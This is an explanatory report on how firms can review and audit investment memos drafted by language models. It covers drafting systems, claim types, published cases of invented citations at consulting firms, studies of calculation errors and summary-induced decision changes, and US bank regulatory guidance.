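# Reviewing and auditing investment analyses drafted by language models

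## Investment documents drafted by language models, and what a reviewer must be able to check

Investment firms and banks use an investment memo to decide whether to commit money. The memo sets out the investment thesis, which is the argument that the investment should pay off, along with the facts and assumptions behind it. It also reports the findings of due diligence, the investigation of a company, fund or borrower before any money is committed. In a fund, the memo goes to the investment committee, which approves or rejects the deal. A bank's credit memo serves the same purpose for a loan. Some firms now use a large language model (LLM), a model trained on text to generate text, to write the first draft.

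Drafting with a language model changes the reviewer's position more than it changes the document. An analyst who types a revenue figure into a memo has normally just looked at the accounts. A reviewer who receives a finished draft from a model has not seen the sources for any of its sentences, and has to trace each one to its evidence, if the system left a way to do so.

In an invented deal, a fund is considering buying 40% of a private manufacturer. The company had revenue of $84.0m last year, up from $70.0m the year before, and EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, a rough measure of operating profit) of $12.6m. Its net debt (borrowings less cash) is $25.2m. At 10 times EBITDA, the whole business is worth $126.0m. Subtracting the net debt leaves $100.8m for the shareholders, and 40% of that is $40.3m.

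The draft memo contains 120 claims, where a claim is the smallest statement that a reviewer can check on its own. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four LLM systems write 1,440 memos on listed companies. Those memos were 900 to 1,200 words long and contained an average of 48 to 63 claims, depending on the system. At that density, a memo with 120 claims would be somewhat over 2,000 words long, which is fairly short.

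### From the data room to the commitment of money

The seller starts the process through its advisers, who write an information memorandum, which is a sales document, and open a virtual data room, an online store of accounts, contracts, leases and correspondence. Much of the evidence therefore comes from a party that wants the sale to happen. A language model may also have written some of it. *VCs backed the AI boom. Now founders are burying them in slop* (Robbins, 2026) describes founders' use of AI in emails and pitch decks as the latest screening test for venture capitalists. Tracing a market-size claim to a pitch deck shows only that the founders included it.

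The fund's deal team then sorts and reads the documents, with help from outside lawyers and accountants where needed. *From Data Room to Report* (2026) presents LEXI, a system for the legal part of this work, developed with a corporate law firm. LEXI sorts incoming documents by area of due diligence and extracts answers to a fixed list of questions. Lawyers review these answers before LEXI prepares report content from them, so they can catch a wrong answer about a contract before it reaches the report. The lawyers remain responsible for the legal assessment.

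An analyst on the deal team uses the drafting system to produce a memo from the collected material. Colleagues check the memo against the sources, correct it and challenge its reasoning. How thoroughly they do this should depend on what is at stake. A named person then signs off on the memo, and it goes to the committee.

Committee members mostly work from the memo and their own questions to the deal team, and few open the data room. They approve the deal, refuse it or send the team back for more work. Advent International, a private equity firm with roughly $100 billion under management, now uses a model to help prepare for these decisions. Its co-chair, James Brocklebank, says in *‘Excited and terrified’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) that Advent trained the model on 13 years of committee papers, including those for deals it turned down, and that the model compares the assumptions in each new memo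 with what happened before. For example, it might flag that no company of this type has reached the assumed margin. He says it is "not a voting member or anything like that".

After approval, the fund's authorised signatories sign the purchase agreement, and the fund pays the $40.3m at closing, sometimes weeks later. Once the agreement binds the fund, correcting the memo no longer changes the price.

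### How a drafting system works

The simplest design puts all the source documents into the model's prompt and asks for the memo in one go. Luo and colleagues ran two of their four systems this way. They estimated that each system would take in 105.9 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) and produce 0.46 million to generate 360 memos, or roughly 294,000 tokens of source material for each 1,300-token memo. At their prices, a memo cost between about 4 cents and $1.51 to generate, depending on the model, so a fund can easily produce more drafts than its staff have time to check.

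Larger systems retrieve material as they need it. The software stores a numerical representation of each document or passage. When it receives a query, for example about customer contracts, it returns the items whose representations are closest to the query's. *FinanceHarness* (Xiao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that works this way. Its main model repeatedly searches, opens a source and chooses the next step, within a fixed budget. A lighter model reads long documents and extracts the evidence, so the model that writes the report may see an extract instead of the full text. Separate tools fetch exact data and perform calculations and valuations. This is sensible because a language model generates text piece by piece and can present a wrong sum in confident wording.

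FinanceHarness composes a report's numbered citations from the sources the model visited, and can add them afterwards if the draft has none. A final pass prompts the model to soften or attribute any claim it cannot tie to something it read or computed. A citation added after drafting points to a source the system opened, but the sentence may have come from somewhere else, including the model's memory, so the reviewer still has to open the source and check that it supports the sentence.

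Other systems divide the report among several agents, each a model with its own instructions and tools. *A Multi-Agent Orchestration Framework for Venture Capital Due Diligence* (Alexandrou and Pramatari, 2026) describes one that a single Greek venture fund has used. Separate agents cover the sector, the competition, the news and investment signals. For the finances, the software fetches official filings from the Greek Business Registry, and a summarising agent reduces them to a few standard figures, each with a citation to the PDF and page. A "researcher" agent merges these summaries into a note, which an "analyst" agent uses to write the executive summary, the attractiveness scores and the recommendations.

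So the agent that makes the recommendation works from a note based on summaries of the filings. Suppose a footnote in the manufacturer's accounts said that the $12.6m of EBITDA excludes a one-off cost. A committee member could read about that exclusion only if the summary, the note and the final assessment each included it. Alexandrou and Pramatari describe page citations for the financial figures but none for the final assessment, the part most likely to sway a reader.

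The system handles missing data better. If neither the registry nor commercial databases hold a company's figures, it prints "Not Found" in the report, with the same formatting as a real entry. A reviewer can see that gap and act on it, which is hard to do with a plausible number the model made up.

### Use by banks and fund managers in 2026

Regulators count AI use in categories much broader than investment memos. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees broker-dealers in the United States, published its 2026 oversight report in December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, FINRA named summarisation and information extraction as the top use of generative AI among its members. FINRA's list also includes drafting, in a category that covers both reports and marketing material.

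British figures are older, dating from 2024. According to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of firms used AI. They also found that foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs, made up 17% of use cases. The two authorities opened a new survey in 2026, with results due by the end of the year, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

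*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), based on a worldwide industry survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), describes a move from classical machine learning towards generative and increasingly autonomous systems. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services* quotes the survey's finding of a "deep execution gap" between early experiments and use across whole institutions. The survey also found that most use cases are in back-office functions such as software engineering and data management. A high overall adoption figure is therefore weak evidence that models are drafting investment memos.

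The firms' own statements are more direct on this, though less neutral. According to PYMNTS's *Private Equity Turns to AI as a New Value Engine*, which cites a 2025 Axios report, Brightstar Capital Partners, a private equity firm with roughly $5 billion in assets, has created dozens of internal agents that review information memorandums, map markets and draft initial memos. Brightstar's chief executive said that a review that once took hours now takes minutes, but a faster review may not find the same problems. ION Analytics reports that EQT, another large private equity firm, now uses its Motherbrain system, which it first used to find deals, as a sounding board for the investment committee, and that people at such firms still make the final decisions.

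Dechert's *How AI Is Changing Private Equity's Deal Decisions* (2026) draws on a survey of 100 senior private equity executives in the third quarter of 2026, in which 54% put due diligence among the three areas where they expected AI use to grow most. These are expectations, and a law firm that advises on deals commissioned the survey. The article also quotes a remark that dealmakers sometimes abandon a transaction because of AI analysis. If so, review has to cover the deals a firm rejects as well as those it makes, even though the committee gets no memo on a deal the team has already dropped.

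### Five kinds of claim

A reviewer cannot check all 120 claims in the same way, because some can be checked against the accounts but others cannot be settled by any document. Luo and colleagues sorted the claims in their memos into eight kinds, from reported values to disclaimers, and matched each kind to an operation such as looking up a number or recalculating a change. Five kinds are enough for a memo that ends in a decision.

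| Kind of claim | Example from the deal | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | Revenue was $84.0m last year | The figure in the accounts, for the same company, period and definition |
| Calculated figure | Revenue grew by 20.0%; EBITDA is 15.0% of revenue | Each input, then the formula and the arithmetic |
| Estimate | A business like this is worth 10 times EBITDA | The comparable deals or forecasts behind the number, and the effect of changing it |
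| Inference | Growth came from new customers and should continue | Whether the evidence supports it, and what else could explain the growth |
| Recommendation | Buy 40% for $40.3m | Whether it follows from the other claims, at this price and with these risks |

One sentence often contains several kinds of claim. "Revenue grew by 20% to $84.0m because the company won new customers" contains a fact, a calculation and an inference, and a reviewer who finds the $84.0m in the accounts has confirmed only the fact. The count of 120 therefore depends on the rule for splitting sentences, and sorting the claims by kind also takes judgement. People audited 500 of the claim records that Luo and colleagues' software had extracted and found that 91% had the right type.

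A calculated figure can also contain a hidden estimate. Anyone with a calculator can confirm the $40.3m, but it depends on the estimated multiple of 10. At 9 times EBITDA, the business is worth $113.4m, the equity $88.2m and the stake $35.3m, about $5.0m less, even though no figure in the accounts has changed. It helps to label a calculated figure by its weakest input. Similarly, the fact that management expects a certain revenue next year is an observed fact, which a document can confirm, but the revenue itself is an estimate.

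The last two kinds are the hardest to check by comparing a memo with its sources. Luo and colleagues forbade their systems to give ratings, valuations or price targets, so their memos do not make a real recommendation. Even so, in the one memo for which they list every claim, on the retailer Home Depot, 11 of 47 claims received the label "not applicable", including the overall verdict that the evidence was "constructive". A checker that works claim by claim can approve every number in a memo without assessing the conclusion the committee will act on.

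### Traceability, auditability, review and sign-off

Traceability means that a reader can follow each claim back to the source passage, data or calculation behind it. Auditability means that someone who took no part in the work can later establish how the firm made and checked the document. It depends on an audit trail, the time-ordered record of inputs, model calls, edits, reviews and approvals. "Human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve an output before anyone uses it. A sign-off is a named person's recorded statement that defined checks took place and that others may rely on the document for a stated purpose.

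Readers can easily mistake one of these for evidence of the rest. Suppose the draft on the manufacturer arrives with a correct citation for every fact and figure, and the deal team forwards it to the committee unread. The memo is traceable, but nobody has reviewed it, so nobody has asked whether 10 is a reasonable multiple or looked for what the draft leaves out. If the model left out a contract that lets the largest customer leave, checking the citations would not reveal it, because the memo has no sentence about that contract.

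Or suppose an associate spends two days on the draft, checks every figure and corrects several in the word processor, and a partner signs the result. The firm keeps the final file but discards the prompt, the record of the model version and the first draft. A year later, when the investment has gone wrong, no one can establish which sentences the model wrote, what the associate changed or which version of the accounts either of them used, even though the memo was properly reviewed and signed. Running the system again would not answer these questions, since Alexandrou and Pramatari warn that repeated runs on identical inputs may produce different text, though they have not measured how much it varies.

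A firm can have the log and the approval step and still lack links from claims to evidence. Anthropic's *Agents for financial services* announced ten templates for financial work in May 2026, and Quartz (2026) lists drafting credit memos among their tasks. In the hosted version, by Anthropic's account, compliance staff can inspect every tool call in a full audit log, and users review and approve the work before anyone acts on it. Luo and colleagues found that the public code describes each output as "staged for human sign-off", but they found no systematic way of checking whether the sources support the individual claims in a note, so the person who signs has to do that check.

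Published guidance recommends a mix of these properties. Goodwin's summary of the FINRA report lists logs of prompts and outputs, tracking of model versions and validation by a person. In *The New Quant*, a survey of LLMs in trading, Fu (2025) also recommends logging retrievals and tool calls, and providing citations and intermediate calculations that someone can audit before the trade. Cambridge Associates, an investment adviser, describes in *ODD in Focus* what it looks for when it vets fund managers, including audit trails, a record of prompt versions for critical processes and human review of all AI output. Neither Goodwin's summary nor *ODD in Focus* specifies what a reviewer has to do with a memo of 120 claims before the firm may call it validated.

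## How drafts go wrong, and how often

How a reviewer should handle the 120 claims depends on which errors to expect. Seven kinds of error recur in the studies and published failures of 2025 and 2026, and some take more work to notice than others.

| Error | Example in the draft on the manufacturer | How a reviewer can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A trade-association study, cited for market growth, that nobody ever published | Looking for the document |
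| Real source that does not support the claim | The largest customer's contract, cited as proof that the customer will stay until 2029, although it allows the customer to leave on 90 days' notice | Opening the document and reading the passage |
| Wrong period or unit | Growth of "20% a year over three years", when the rise from $70.0m to $84.0m took one year | Comparing dates, currencies and units with the source |
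| Wrong formula | A price of $50.4m for the stake, which is 40% of the whole business with the net debt forgotten | Redoing the calculation, which gives $40.3m |
| Omitted caveat | EBITDA of $12.6m without the footnote that it excludes a one-off cost | Reading the accounts for what the memo leaves out |
| Unstable recommendation | "Buy" in one run and "refuse" in the next, from the same documents | Running the system again |
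| Tilt peculiar to one model | One model recommends nearly every deal, while another recommends half of the same deals | Comparing models, or one model's record over many deals |

A reviewer can find an invented source, a misused source, a wrong period or a wrong formula by checking the memo's claims one at a time. This method misses an omitted caveat because there is no sentence to check. Instability and tilt can't be detected from a single memo. How easy an error is to find has little to do with how much damage it can do. For example, anyone with a calculator could find in a minute that the memo forgot the net debt, but that error would make the fund overpay by $10.1m.

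### Invented and misused sources

The best-documented case is a long report that Deloitte's Australian firm delivered in 2025 to the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. It covered a computer system that, according to CFO Dive, automates penalties in the welfare system. In August a journalist sent the department a list of errors that a welfare academic had found, and the department later released the list among other papers. Deloitte had cited two works by Lisa Burton Crawford, on six pages, and she confirmed that neither exists. It had also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to justify design principles for the system. According to the journalist, Carney was actually arguing against excessive conditions on welfare.

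Fortune (2025) credits the discovery to researcher Chris Rudge and the first news report to the *Australian Financial Review*. It adds that the original version contained made-up quotations from a federal court judge.

Deloitte told Australia's Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had likely contributed to the errors. A firm might exempt this kind of citation work from its AI rules because it seems clerical. The employment department had agreed to the use of AI tools to analyse computer code, but it complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused the false citations.

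Deloitte then reviewed the report under the direction of its chief risk officer, corrected the references and the summary of the court case, and said that the report's findings and recommendations stood. A reader of the original had no way to know which citations mattered, though Deloitte may be right if the findings came from the analysis of the system and mostly didn't depend on the citations. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked for the final instalment of A$97,587.11 back, and Fortune (2025) later reported that Deloitte had to pay a partial refund. The web page for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records another corrected version in February 2026, so Deloitte's review evidently didn't fix everything. According to Raconteur, Deloitte's C$1.6 million health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador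 contained at least four citations to works that do not exist.

EY Canada's *Points of Attack*, a 44-page report on fraud in customer loyalty programmes, contained wrong numbers as well as false sources. EY published it in late 2025 to market its cybersecurity business. In May 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, published its findings about the report. According to Raconteur, 16 of the 27 citations were to sources that do not exist, and another four might not exist online.

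GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* also follows individual figures through the report. The report gives $200 billion on one page as the value of all loyalty points in the world, of which 30% to 50% go unused, and on another as the value of the unused points alone, which would make the total at least $400 billion. It also gives an 89% rise in fraud attacks as the increase "since 2019" in one place and as the increase from 2018 to 2019 in another. Only the 2018 to 2019 increase has a real source. A reviewer could have caught both contradictions from the report alone by listing every use of the same number.

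For its figure of $200 billion in unused points, EY's study cited a McKinsey report that does not exist. GPTZero found the same invented title in a post published six months earlier on a small financial technology site. An invented citation can therefore enter a draft from the web as well as from the model, so finding it on a second website does not confirm that the source exists. EY removed the study and said it was reviewing how it came to be published. According to The Indian Express, EY also said the study was not connected to any client project.

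KPMG's case best illustrates sources that exist but do not support the text. In October 2025 KPMG International published *Total Experience*, a report on customer service that includes case studies of companies using AI agents. In the next part of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, investigators checked the KPMG report's 45 citations. Five accurately cited real sources, 28 resembled a real source but had a paraphrased title or some invented part, and 12 were too vague to trace.

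GPTZero then compared the 33 sources it could trace with the passages that cited them. It labelled 12 as supporting the passage, seven as supporting part of it and 14 as not supporting it. One of the 14 is a Microsoft page about the telecoms company KPN. It was cited for the use of AI agents, but the "agents" on the page are people. Another is a 2019 press release from the Japanese railway JR East that does not mention AI.

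GPTZero's labels for citation accuracy hardly match its labels for source support. Only one of the five accurate citations led to a source that fully supported the text, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. A tool that confirms that a source exists therefore saves the reviewer very little reading. The labels are one company's judgement, and some are debatable. For example, GPTZero marked a source on Mercedes-Benz as partial support, reasoning that a human researcher would be unlikely to choose one of such poor quality, but a source's quality is a separate issue from whether it supports the text.

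According to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI*, the *Financial Times* also verified the inaccuracies. The Irish Times' *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* reports that the false case studies included one on the bank UBS, and that KPMG withdrew the report from some websites after learning of the problems. By then, several trade publications and a major Czech newspaper had covered the report.

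GPTZero later reported similar faults at two more firms, PwC and Accenture. The worst example in Business Standard's *PwC reports riddled with AI-generated errors, fake citations* is a framework called "Citizen Pulse", which four governments were supposedly using. None of the cited sources supported this, and PwC said it was updating a limited number of citations. GPTZero also rejected 15 of the 89 sources in one Accenture report. Dagens PS's *Pinsamt för hela konsultbranschen*, a Swedish article, adds that the report ranked Ghana 47th in an index of governments' readiness for AI, when the index put Ghana 141st. TechRadar's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* reports that Accenture denies AI was the cause and blames human error. GPTZero concedes that its analysis does not prove that AI wrote the text. A reviewer who looked up the index would have found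 the wrong rank whether a person or AI had written it.

In every case that Dagens PS lists, someone outside the firm found the errors. The newspaper points out that its list covers only cases that became public, so it doesn't show how many errors firms catch in time. GPTZero uses an automated search to find reports with bad citations and then writes about those, so the proportions above are not general error rates either.

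None of these documents was an investment memo, and none is known to have led to an investment loss. A brief news search found no documented case of a loss caused by an AI error in due diligence. This is weak evidence of safety, because a fund that lost money this way would have little reason to announce it, and a deal based on a 2025 memo may take years to fail. Mondaq's *The Hidden Risks Of AI-Generated Due Diligence*, a legal commentary, gives a hypothetical example in which a tool reports 47 clauses that take effect when a company changes hands. Three of them are made up, and the tool has missed two real ones in side letters. The missed clauses would probably hurt the buyer more than the invented ones, and checking the 47 reported clauses would not uncover them.

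### Wrong figures and broken calculations

Consulting reports contain few calculations. The most complete list of errors in financial reasoning comes from *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), by two researchers at the CNMV, Spain's securities regulator. From April 2025 to January 2026, they had ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity score the 35 companies in Spain's main share index every month on how likely each was to beat the market. They tried a casual request, then a structured prompt that fixed the financial measures and their weights, and then the same prompt followed by a person's corrections.

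The failures were sorted into 22 types in four groups, one of which concerns finding data. In that group, one model used the accounts of Amadeus Fire AG for Amadeus IT Group, a different company, and another answer relied on a closing price of 18.40 that appeared nowhere in the data. Models also combined 2025 earnings per share with a 2024 share price and misread table rows on web pages.

A second group of errors concerns what the figures mean. Models treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, when it may mean that the share is cheap. They combined debt in dollars with a market value in euros. In one case, a model produced a price-to-earnings ratio of 22 solely from a description of the company as "overvalued". The invented ratio is harder to recognize as unsupported than the adjective, because a precise number looks as if someone had looked it up.

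Drafts also contain calculation errors. One gave a weighted score of 0.71 instead of 0.56. Models replaced missing earnings with zero and continued the calculation. Some averages of two measures fell outside the range between them, which is impossible, and a reviewer can spot this without opening any source. Running the arithmetic in code would prevent most of these mistakes, but it would not prevent a model from using the accounts of the wrong company named Amadeus.

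Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's last group of errors covers how models handle the task as a whole. Models gave every bank the same default score of 0.85, or lowered a score from 0.58 to 0.55 to reflect "uncertainty" without any stated method. Sometimes a model read a whole attachment in one query and only a small part of it in an equivalent one. Models also acknowledged an error when someone pointed it out, then kept using the wrong figure. An associate who has the drafting system correct the manufacturer's EBITDA margin therefore still has to check the margin in the next draft, and every figure that depends on it.

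When the researchers added official filings, DeepSeek often failed to process the long ones in full, and its results got worse, though later versions did better. A record that a file was uploaded therefore doesn't show that the model used all of it.

Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk give no error rates because, they say, rates depend too much on the prompt, the model and chance. They found that the models improved a good deal over the ten months, but all four groups of failure persisted in January 2026. Developers have released newer models since then, but the catalogue will probably stay useful as a list of places to check for longer than any rate would have.

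It is less clear how much the corrections improved the forecasts. The researchers used the scores to build imaginary portfolios, which beat the index by an average of 0.35% a month with the casual request, 2.24% with the structured prompt and 3.04% with a person's corrections. But these averages come from ten monthly results, and the researchers urge caution. The models predicted the direction correctly for 57.9% of stocks with the structured prompt and 57.1% after correction. The study is stronger evidence that an informed person can find errors in these analyses than that removing the errors leads to better investments.

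### Summaries that change the decision

A memo can be free of all these errors and still mislead, because the system that drafts it has to leave nearly everything out.

*When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a summary changes the conclusion a reader draws. The study used 300 management discussion sections from quarterly filings and 297 earnings call transcripts, all from large US companies in the S&P 100 and covering the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. A language model compressed each document into 20 bullet points, about 4% of the original length.

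A second model, the decision model, then read either the original or the summary. It estimated the probability that the share's return over the next quarter would be a loss of more than 5% ("bear"), a gain of more than 5% ("bull") or something in between ("neutral"). Lee and colleagues averaged three readings of each text. They ran the experiment with two decision models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, and averaged the results.

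A decision flip occurs when the most probable of the three outcomes differs between the original and the summary. The flip rate is the share of documents for which this happens. Since beliefs can move a long way without a flip, Lee and colleagues also report the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the three probabilities, ignoring their signs:

distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

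Suppose the original leads to 20% bear, 30% neutral and 50% bull, and the summary leads to 30%, 45% and 25%. The changes are 10, 15 and 25 percentage points, so the distance is 0.25. The most probable outcome has moved from bull to neutral, so this is also a flip. If the summary had led to 20%, 38% and 42%, the distance would be 0.08, and the decision would still be bull.

| What the decision model read | Flip rate, filings | Flip rate, calls | Distance, filings | Distance, calls |
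|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original, a second time | 7.0% | 5.7% | 0.050 | 0.041 |
| A simple summary | 31.5% | 24.9% | 0.153 | 0.128 |
| Two models' summaries, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% | 0.121 | 0.114 |
| A summary written to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% | 0.096 | 0.111 |
| The better of two such summaries, after an audit | 19.5% | 19.9% | 0.096 | 0.106 |

GPT-5.4 mini's simple summaries, shown in the table, changed the decision on about 95 of the 300 filings. When the decision model reread the original filings, it changed its decision on about 21, so its inconsistency explains only a small part of the flips. Lee and colleagues tried four models as summarisers, and all had flip rates more than twice the rereading rate. Methods that shorten a text by deleting individual words did worse, with flip rates between 40.8% and 59.7%.

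Longer summaries helped only partly. On a subset of 150 documents, Lee and colleagues varied the summary length from 5 to 40 bullet points. As the summaries got longer, the probabilities moved closer to those from the original documents, but the flip rate stayed well above the rereading rate.

To find out what the summaries had lost, the study used a model to split each document into single facts and label each one. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. Context facts change how to read that signal, such as the fact that the rise came from a one-time order. The rest is boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in their summaries. The drop was much smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter.

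They then added some of the missing facts back to the summaries that had caused a flip. Adding context facts to the filing summaries restored the original decision in 37% of cases, against 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts. For calls, the figures were 33% and 19% to 27%. This suggests that missing context causes some of the flips. But the labelling instructions defined a context fact as one whose removal would change how the decision model reads a headline, so these facts had already been selected as likely to matter. Nearly two thirds of the flips on filings also remained after the context was restored, so there must be another cause, perhaps the choice of headlines or their balance.

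The remedy has two parts. The first is a different instruction, which tells the model to keep the comparison, caveat or offsetting fact that gives each point its meaning, and to write a summary that leads to the same judgement as the full text. In the second, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash each write such a summary, and another model audits both. The auditor looks for claims and omissions on which the summaries differ, and makes at least four checks by searching the source for the relevant words and reading short passages around them. It rates each summary on whether it claims more than the source supports and on how much of the important material it covers. It then picks the summary that overclaims less, or the one with better coverage if they overclaim about equally.

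The auditor is not allowed to edit the summary it picks, because in early trials editing tended to break the context that the summary had preserved and made the decisions less faithful. This is awkward for an investment team, which usually fixes drafts by editing them. But a model made the edits in those trials, and an analyst who has read the source may well do better.

On a call held by the defence company Lockheed Martin, for example, managers said they could not yet quantify the opportunity from the planned "Golden Dome" missile shield and could not rule out further problems with older programmes. One summary called Golden Dome a main source of new upside and left out the warning about older programmes, and the decision model that read it chose "bull". The auditor picked the other summary, which kept both qualifications, and the decision model chose "neutral", as it did with the full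 transcript.

Most of the improvement on filings came from the new instruction, which lowered the flip rate from 31.5% to 21.2%. Adding the second model and the audit lowered it to 19.5%, but that further drop is not statistically significant. On calls, the new instruction alone made no significant difference. The full procedure did significantly better there than a simple summary when Gemini was the decision model, but not when Claude was. Better instructions are free, so a firm should try them before it pays for an auditor, though the audit is inexpensive at about 3 cents a filing, against 2 cents for a simple summary. Even after the audit, about one decision in five still flipped, roughly three times the rereading rate.

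Lee and colleagues also tried the procedure in a commercial product that forecasts share prices for institutional investors. They report 59.5% fewer flips than with simple summaries, and forecasts that correlated better with later returns than those made from the original documents. Because they give only relative changes, it is hard to judge how good the forecasts were.

The flip rates do not carry over directly to an investment committee. Two small, cheap models made the decisions. People or the strongest models of 2026, neither of which took part, might notice that a summary is missing something and ask for it. The decision models were also told not to use valuation, the share price or any outside knowledge, all of which a committee would consider. A flip means only that the summary led to a different decision from the original one, and the new decision may sometimes have been better.

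Other differences point the opposite way. Luo and colleagues' memos were less than half a percent as long as their sources, so they were compressed much more heavily than the text Lee and colleagues tested. Alexandrou and Pramatari's venture-capital system works from summaries of summaries, and Lee and colleagues warn that losses may build up over repeated summarizing, although they measured only one step. People may be affected too. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alessa and colleagues, which found that the framing in model-written text can shift people's decisions about what to buy.

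In the manufacturer's case, a reviewer who receives a summary of the accounts should therefore look first for missing qualifications to the figures that determine the price, most obviously the footnote on the one-off cost. At ten times EBITDA, every $1.0m of that cost that turns out to recur lowers the value of the business by $10.0m and the price of the stake by $4.0m.

### Answers that depend on the run or the model

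A model's judgement of a company depends partly on chance. When Lee and colleagues' decision models read the same original text three times, any two readings disagreed on the most probable outcome about 10% of the time, though the rate differed widely between the two models. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk also saw a score of 0.75 change after an equivalent prompt. A committee that sees only one run cannot tell whether a second would have agreed, and recommendations close to the line between buying and refusing are the most likely to change.

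The choice of model adds to this. Lee and colleagues compared the decisions that followed from four models' summaries of the same documents. On average, two models' summaries led to different decisions for about one document in four. Some of that difference is the ordinary noise of rereading, but some models' summaries consistently made decisions more bearish and others more bullish. A fund that uses one model for everything will carry that model's tilt into every memo, where it looks like a view on the company. The wording of the request can also tilt a draft.

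Trading tests show how strongly a model can lean towards one decision. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, tested agents built on five models from four vendors on 56 large US stocks. In one test, the agents decided whether to buy a stock after it had fallen by at least 3% on bad news, across 409 such falls. An agent based on Google's Gemini judged nearly every fall to be an overreaction and bought after 96% of them. Each of its arguments would have seemed plausible when read alone, so the habit shows only across many decisions. No agent's choices did better than buying after every fall.

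Wang also found that models tested on past events had apparently memorised some of the outcomes, which is a problem for such tests. Given only a stock's ticker symbol and the dates, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly predicted the direction of the price after 59.2% of earnings announcements from before the end of its training data, and after 53.3% of later ones. A Gemini-based agent that could see the stocks' names gained 0.33% per announcement before its training cutoff and lost 0.26% per announcement after it.

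Trading profits are a poor measure of analysts' work, since a trade can make or lose money however careful the analysis was. Wang's results therefore don't give an error rate for memos. But the problem with memory applies to any firm that tests a drafting system on its old deals, at least where the press reported the outcomes. The model may recommend the winners because those reports were in its training data. Wang's solution is to hide the names and use events from after the training cutoff. A private equity fund may have only a handful of deals that recent, most of them too new for anyone to know the result.

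## Setting the depth of review and the terms of sign-off

A firm should decide how much review a memo will get before anyone drafts it. If a reviewer is meant to trace each figure to a page in the accounts, the drafting system has to record the page. The finished draft is also a poor guide to how much checking it needs, since a model writes wrong figures as smoothly as right ones. Waiting for the draft also usually means making the decision under a deadline.

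At that stage the firm already knows how much money depends on the document and whether the decision can be undone. It also knows how much work the system does between human checks, how sensitive the data is, and how easily a reader can trace the output to its sources.

The depth of review should depend on both the size of an investment and how easily it can be reversed. A fund that puts $40.3m into a large listed company because of a faulty memo can usually sell the shares within days. A 40% stake in a private manufacturer has no such ready market, so the fund may have to keep it for years or accept a low price. The committee can easily withdraw its approval until the fund signs the purchase agreement, so review is most valuable before then.

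How autonomously a system works affects where the reviewer has to start. LEXI, the legal system described earlier, stops for lawyers to check its answers before it writes the report, so a later reviewer can rely partly on their checks. If agents summarise the filings, merge the summaries and write the recommendation, and nobody reads the intermediate output, the reviewer has to start from the filings.

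Poor traceability slows review. With a page reference, a reviewer might confirm the $12.6m of EBITDA in two minutes, but without one the same check might take half an hour in the data room. A reviewer with a fixed number of hours will then check fewer claims in the draft they have least reason to trust. Sensitive data needs separate controls, because checking more sentences would not prevent a leak. A leak of the manufacturer's customer contracts would do harm even if every sentence in the memo were right. The firm has to restrict which systems may read the data room and who may see the output.

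Firms like to turn such factors into scores, but an average is a bad way to combine them. Suppose each factor gets a score from 1 (little risk) to 4. The memo on the manufacturer might get 4 for size, 4 for irreversibility, 3 for data, 1 for autonomy and 1 for traceability. The average is 2.6, near the middle of the scale, because good page references have offset the fact that the fund can't get its money back. It is safer to let size and reversibility set a minimum depth of review, and let the other factors only raise it.

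### What US bank regulators expect

In 2011, American bank regulators issued joint guidance on model risk, the harm that wrong or misused models can do, under the Federal Reserve number SR 11-7. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced it with SR 26-2, which the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. That bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that take actions by themselves) as "novel and rapidly evolving".

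A memo-drafting system would have fit the guidance poorly anyway. The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, and they exclude simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations. A single credit memo can therefore include a probability of default from a statistical model that the guidance covers and an explanation of that probability from a language model that it doesn't. A reviewer can't infer from the bank's validation of the default model that the explanation is sound.

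Even where the guidance applies, the agencies say that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, says the guidance leaves bankers to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

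The OCC addressed the excluded systems on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). After an executive order, federal agencies use "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence, so the term includes an ordinary drafting tool. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the OCC was the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically on AI. State bank supervisors had published their own in September.

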